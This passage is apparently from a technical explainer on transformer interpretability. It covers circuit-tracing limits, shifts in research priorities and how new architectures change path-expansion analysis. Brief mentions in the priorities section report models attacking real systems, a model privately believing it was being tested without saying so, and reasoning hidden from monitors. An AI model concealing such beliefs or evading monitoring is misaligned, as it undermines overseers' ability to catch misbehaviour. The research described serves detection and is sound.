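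The error terms limit these explanations. If an MLP layer writes (5, 1) and its features write (4, 1), the error is (1, 0). That extra 1 affects later features, but the graph can't show which tokens or features produced it. A substitute can also compute the right output in a different way from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features inside the original model. Training the features takes a lot of compute and has to be repeated for each new model. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the heads attended where they did, which Kamath and colleagues later addressed separately.

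### Changing priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which published both the original framework and circuit tracing, used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The practical reasons include the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability.

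Some researchers are still trying to understand the components. Tigges, Kowal and Cammarata work at Goodfire, a company that is studying neurons directly, and Shone and Dunlap's paper came from Anthropic itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as separate research orientations.

The goal has changed considerably, and one of the newer tools describes what a residual-stream vector contains at one point in the model without explaining how the MLP layers put it there. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did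 not write this down.

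## Does the account still hold for current architectures?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the residual stream at any layer as the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. That description fails for some of the largest open-weight models of 2026. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several streams per token and mixes them between layers. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, each layer takes its own weighted sum of earlier outputs. Attention and MLP layers have changed too. Freezing still makes nearly all of these models linear on a single text, but researchers have to freeze more and can learn less from the weights alone.

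### Heads that share what they read

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but use the same keys and values, which saves memory. Head h in group g has

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g  and  W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g

Each head still has a QK and an OV circuit when heads share keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* gives eight sets of keys and values, with head size 128, as a common configuration. If such a layer has 64 heads, eight heads share each set, and none of them can match on anything that the key matrix W_K^g discards. Their K-composition scores with an earlier head are therefore related, and a test that treats them as eight independent pairs may find too many links.

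Multi-head latent attention (MLA) first compresses each source into a short vector W_D z_j, from which every head computes its own keys and values. Qasim and colleagues cite a 93.3% memory saving for it in DeepSeek-V2. Apart from any normalization of the short vector and separate coordinates for position, the circuits only gain a factor:

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_UK^h W_D  and  W_OV^h = W_O^h W_UV^h W_D

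All heads in the layer now read sources through W_D. DeepSeek-V4 goes further and uses one vector as both key and value for every head. A head can still match on one property and copy another, but only if the vector has room for both and W_Q and W_O use different parts of it.

### Normalized queries and keys

DeepSeek-V4 also applies RMSNorm to each query and key just before the dot product, to stop attention scores from exploding. Without the learned gains, the score becomes

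√d_head · (W_Q x_i · W_K x_j) / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖)

This score is no longer bilinear. Its numerator still splits into pairs of features, but a feature that adds nothing to the key's dot product with the query can still lower the score by lengthening the key. If the query and key lengths are held fixed, the split is exact again. The residual stream's own normalization scale cancels, because scaling x_j scales the key by the same factor.

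The score also can't exceed √d_head, or about 11.3 for a head of size 128, unless the gains raise that limit. If one source among a million scored 11.3 and the others scored 0, it would get only 7.6% of the attention. In DeepSeek-V4 the normalized key is also the value, so the OV circuit needs a frozen scale as well.

### Windows, compressed sources and selection

A sliding window changes only the mask, giving source positions too far back a score of minus infinity. The equations still hold, but some paths disappear. A previous-token head still works if the window includes the previous token, but an induction head can match distant text directly only in a layer whose attention reaches that text. According to Qasim and colleagues, 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B use sliding windows.

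Compression changes more. DeepSeek-V4 merges the key-value vectors of a run of tokens into one entry, with separate weights for each coordinate. Let S_j hold the weights for token j. Ignoring rotation and normalization, a head's output from these entries is

h_i = Σ_b A_ib Σ_(j in b) W_O (S_j ⊙ W_KV x_j)

where b runs over the entries. The attention pattern now shows only which entry a head used, not which token in it, and each token has its own OV matrix. The model adds a window of uncompressed recent tokens, since a query can't attend to the compressed entry that contains its own position.

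In some layers, a separate set of small heads, the indexer, scores the entries, and the main heads can attend only to the highest-scoring ones. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes a similar selection of up to 2,048 token positions in 24 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An entry outside the selection gets no attention, however well it matches the query under W_QK. Explaining why a head attended to an entry therefore also requires explaining why the indexer selected it.

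### Sinks and gates

DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term e^(z′) to the softmax denominator of each head. The attention weights then sum to less than one, so a head can output almost nothing without attending to a useless token. For example, if there is one source token with score 0 and z′ = 3, that token gets a weight of 0.047. The sum of paths still works when the attention patterns are frozen, but a product of two patterns no longer gives a weighted average.

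Gates matter more for the algebra. In the usual design, the destination's stream vector determines a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the head's result:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O (g_i ⊙ W_V x_j)

A head with this gate can send a noun's gender to one destination and its number to another, which an ordinary head can't do. Each destination has its own OV matrix, so the head is no longer a single product A ⊗ W_OV. Freezing the gate g_i restores linearity. Kimi K3 combines this kind of gating with MLA, and Kimi (2026) credits the gating with making attention more selective.

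### Is there still a pattern in linear attention?

Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 have no softmax attention. They use Kimi Delta Attention, which *Kimi Linear* presents as a linear-attention method with a finite memory. Each head keeps a matrix S, fades it, removes what it had stored under the present key, and stores the new value there:

S_i = M_i S_(i−1) + β_i k_i v_i^T, with M_i = (Id − β_i k_i k_i^T) Diag(α_i)

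Here α_i sets how much each coordinate keeps and β_i how strongly the head writes. The head reads out S_i^T q_i. Unrolling the recursion gives Σ_j Ã_ij v_j, where

Ã_ij = β_j q_i^T M_i M_(i−1) … M_(j+1) k_j

So there is a pattern to freeze, although the model never computes it explicitly. State-space layers fit the same scheme, usually with M_i reduced to a decay. García-Castellanos and colleagues use the term "matrix mixer" for any layer that multiplies the whole sequence by an input-dependent matrix, which includes both softmax attention and these layers.

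The entries of Ã behave differently from attention weights, however. Take two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), no fading, β = 1, and a query (0, 1) at the second token. The second token gets a weight of 0.8. The first gets

q·k_1 − (q·k_2)(k_2·k_1) = 0 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.48

The head subtracts the first value even though the query doesn't match the first key at all, because storing the second token changed what the memory holds. A table of token-to-token scores can't show this, since Ã_ij depends on every token in between.

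Kimi's diagram of K3 also shows short convolutions in these layers, which mix each token's queries, keys and values with those of its neighbours. Olsson and colleagues got one-layer models to perform induction by mixing neighbouring keys in much the same way, so a K3 layer may not need a separate previous-token head. The convolutions also provide information about order. This matters because K3 has no position encoding, as Raschka notes, so W_QK in its softmax layers is the same at every distance.

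### Gated neurons and experts

Each gated neuron (SwiGLU when the gate is a Swish function) still writes along one column of W_out, so direct logit attribution works neuron by neuron. Golden made such layers linear by freezing the Swish factor, but this doesn't settle which of the neuron's two readings of the layer's input its output should be attributed to.

A mixture of experts replaces the MLP layer with many smaller ones, and a router picks a few for each token:

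m = Σ_(e chosen) ρ_e(z) MLP_e(z)

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model whose router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, which allows about 7 × 10^33 different sets in a single layer. A virtual weight between neurons in two experts in different layers matters only on tokens for which the router picks both experts, so a map of all connections in the weights will mostly show links that are inactive on a given token.

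Freezing the router's choices and the factors ρ_e leaves ordinary MLP layers. It doesn't explain why the router chose those experts, just as freezing attention patterns doesn't explain the patterns. A derivative can't fully explain the choice either, because it doesn't account for experts just below the cutoff. In the first few blocks of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts, so one can list the available paths for every vocabulary token without running the model.

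Researchers can still analyze mixture-of-experts models at the level of neurons. Tigges and colleagues described MLP neurons in a Qwen model of this kind.

### Normalization after the component, and parallel layers

Some models normalize what a component writes:

x ← x + LN(f(x))

The stream is still a sum, but the heads in a layer share an output scale, so each head's contribution depends on what the others wrote. Freezing that scale too, which adds one frozen scale per layer, removes this dependence. The original transformer instead used x ← LN(x + f(x)), which rescales the whole stream after every layer. What an early layer writes therefore passes through every later normalization, so the skip path isn't the identity even with all scales frozen.

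Running attention and the MLP in parallel, as Pythia does, simplifies the account. Both read the same input x, so no path runs from a head to the MLP in its own block.

### Two streams and a mixing matrix

Hyper-connections replace the single stream vector with n of them. Put the streams at one position into the rows of a matrix X. Each layer then computes

X ← B X + C f(A X)

The row A combines the streams into one input, the column C distributes the output among them, and the n × n matrix B mixes the streams. An ordinary transformer has n = 1 and A = B = C = 1.

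Suppose there are two streams and two layers, and freezing has turned the layers into matrices F_1 and F_2. The model copies the embedding x into both streams, which we write as s = (1, 1)^T, and combines them at the end with a row r. Multiplying out gives

y = (r B_2 B_1 s) x + (r B_2 C_1)(A_1 s) F_1 x + (r C_2)(A_2 B_1 s) F_2 x + (r C_2)(A_2 C_1)(A_1 s) F_2 F_1 x

Every bracket is a single number, so the paths are the same four as before, each with a coefficient in front. For example, suppose layer 1 reads from and writes to only the first stream, layer 2 reads from and writes to only the second, and the model averages the streams at the end. Both mixing matrices are [0.8 0.2; 0.2 0.8].

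| Path | One stream | Two streams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | 1 | 0 |

Layer 2 receives nothing from layer 1, even if their weights align perfectly. A third layer that reads the second stream would get 0.2 of layer 1's output, because B_2 has moved that much across. In general, a virtual weight from layer j to layer k needs the factor

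A_k B_(k−1) … B_(j+1) C_j

and the skip path is the product of the B's. In the example this is [0.68 0.32; 0.32 0.68], so a vector that starts in the first stream ends up partly in the second. After ten such layers, the two streams would hold almost equal shares.

If training can choose B freely, the product can grow without limit. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product amplified signals up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams. That model's loss suddenly rose about 12,000 steps into training. The paper's constrained version, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, keeps every entry of B non-negative and rescales the rows and columns in turn 20 times so that each sums to approximately one. With this constraint, the largest amplification was about 1.6.

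With exact sums, mixing never changes the average of the streams, so the identity path survives for the average but not for any single stream. This suggests applying the logit lens by combining the streams with r B_L … B_(l+1), as the model would if later layers added nothing. If the model averages its streams at the end, this combination is their average.

These numbers can't be computed from the weights alone, because A, B and C depend partly on the text and differ between positions. When a head moves information from position j to position i, the path includes A from j and C from i. One has to record and freeze all of these values.

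### What the streams do

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four constrained streams. They froze the mixing matrices at their recorded values, set two streams to zero at one layer, and then restored one of the two. They measured how much of the damage to the output distribution this restoration undid, as a share of the total damage, and averaged the result over layers.

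Restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, so either could largely replace the other. The gap was wider for streams 1 and 3, at 67% and 82%. Similarity between the streams' contents did not predict these differences. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which both streams were necessary, so on this evidence the streams are closer to partial copies than to separate channels.

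The model was weak, though, passing the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Frozen mixing also prevents it from rerouting around the damage. A larger model might divide the work more.

### Attention over earlier layers

*Attention Residuals* (2026), from Moonshot's Kimi team, drops the running total. Let v_0 be the embedding and v_i the output of layer i. The input to layer l is

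x_l = Σ_(i<l) α_(i→l) v_i

where the weights α come from a softmax over the earlier outputs, using one learned query vector per layer. With the α's frozen, path expansion works again, and each path's coefficient is the product of the weights along it. A path through layers 2 and 5 gets α_(0→2) α_(2→5) α_(5→out). Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by its last weight.

The idea of a single channel does not hold. A layer can ignore an earlier output without anything erasing it, and a later layer can still use it. One stream vector per token is therefore not enough to continue the computation, although it was enough in the models that Qasim and colleagues tested.

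To save memory, large models apply the softmax only between blocks, so the ordinary sum of outputs still holds within each block. Using about eight blocks keeps most of the benefit, and the block version matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times the compute. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the block version, in which each block spans four attention layers and four expert layers.

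The weights α look like a ready-made map of information flow. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested that on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had to look up a value in a short list of keys and values. For each kind of source, Javadov set its weights to zero, rescaled the others, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer:

| Source | Weight, attention layers | Fall | Weight, MLP layers | Fall |
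| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Last completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the MLP layers, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block but five times the effect. Nearly all of that effect was in the first third of the model. Older blocks mattered mainly to late attention layers. These weights are no more reliable as explanations than the weights in an attention heatmap.

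Javadov also loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model into the same code. The code gave it fixed weights, with 84% on the current block regardless of the text, so these weights show nothing about the model. The findings come from one trained model and one artificial task, on which the trained model chose the right answer out of four 54% of the time.

### Looped layers

A looped model can be unrolled into an ordinary deep transformer whose layers share weights. Path expansion therefore still holds, but a head can now compose with itself across passes. One of the two designs that Liang and colleagues studied adds the embedding to the residual stream before every pass. If we ignore normalization, the direct path in that design carries K copies of the embedding after K passes.

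Patching and the logit lens both worked on these models. In the design that adds the embedding only once, the intermediate answers move along the list of relations instead of staying at one position. When the vector at the fifth position was replaced with one from an example with a different starting entity, the model gave the final answer for that entity in 73% of 14-step problems.

In the other design, Liang and colleagues found a direction that marks whether the model has already used a relation. When they made an unused relation look used, accuracy at step 14 fell to 9.4%, and adding the direction back restored it to 93.8%. A model with shared weights needs such a marker because the same head must do something different on each pass. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) combines loops with several streams, and this adds mixing coefficients after each pass.

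### Effects and workarounds

| Component | Effect on the account | Usual or natural workaround |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouped-query or latent attention | Circuits survive and share a reading side | Analyse the heads of a group together |
| Normalized queries and keys | Score no longer bilinear | Freeze both lengths |
| Sliding window | Fewer paths | Change the mask |
| Compressed or selected sources | Pattern no longer covers single tokens, or depends on an indexer | Freeze merging weights and selection |
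| Learned sink | Weights sum to less than one | None needed once the pattern is frozen |
| Output gate | OV matrix varies by destination | Freeze the gate |
| Linear attention, state-space layers | Implicit pattern, with possible negative weights | Compute the pattern and freeze it |
| Gated MLP | Product of two readings | Freeze one factor |
| Mixture of experts | Paths depend on the router | Freeze the routing |
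| Normalization after a component | Writes share a scale | Freeze the output scale |
| Parallel attention and MLP | Fewer paths | None needed |
| Several streams | Skip path is a product of mixing matrices | Freeze the mixing and keep the coefficients |
| Attention over earlier layers | No single running sum | Freeze the depth weights |
| Looped layers | Layers share weights | Unroll the loop |
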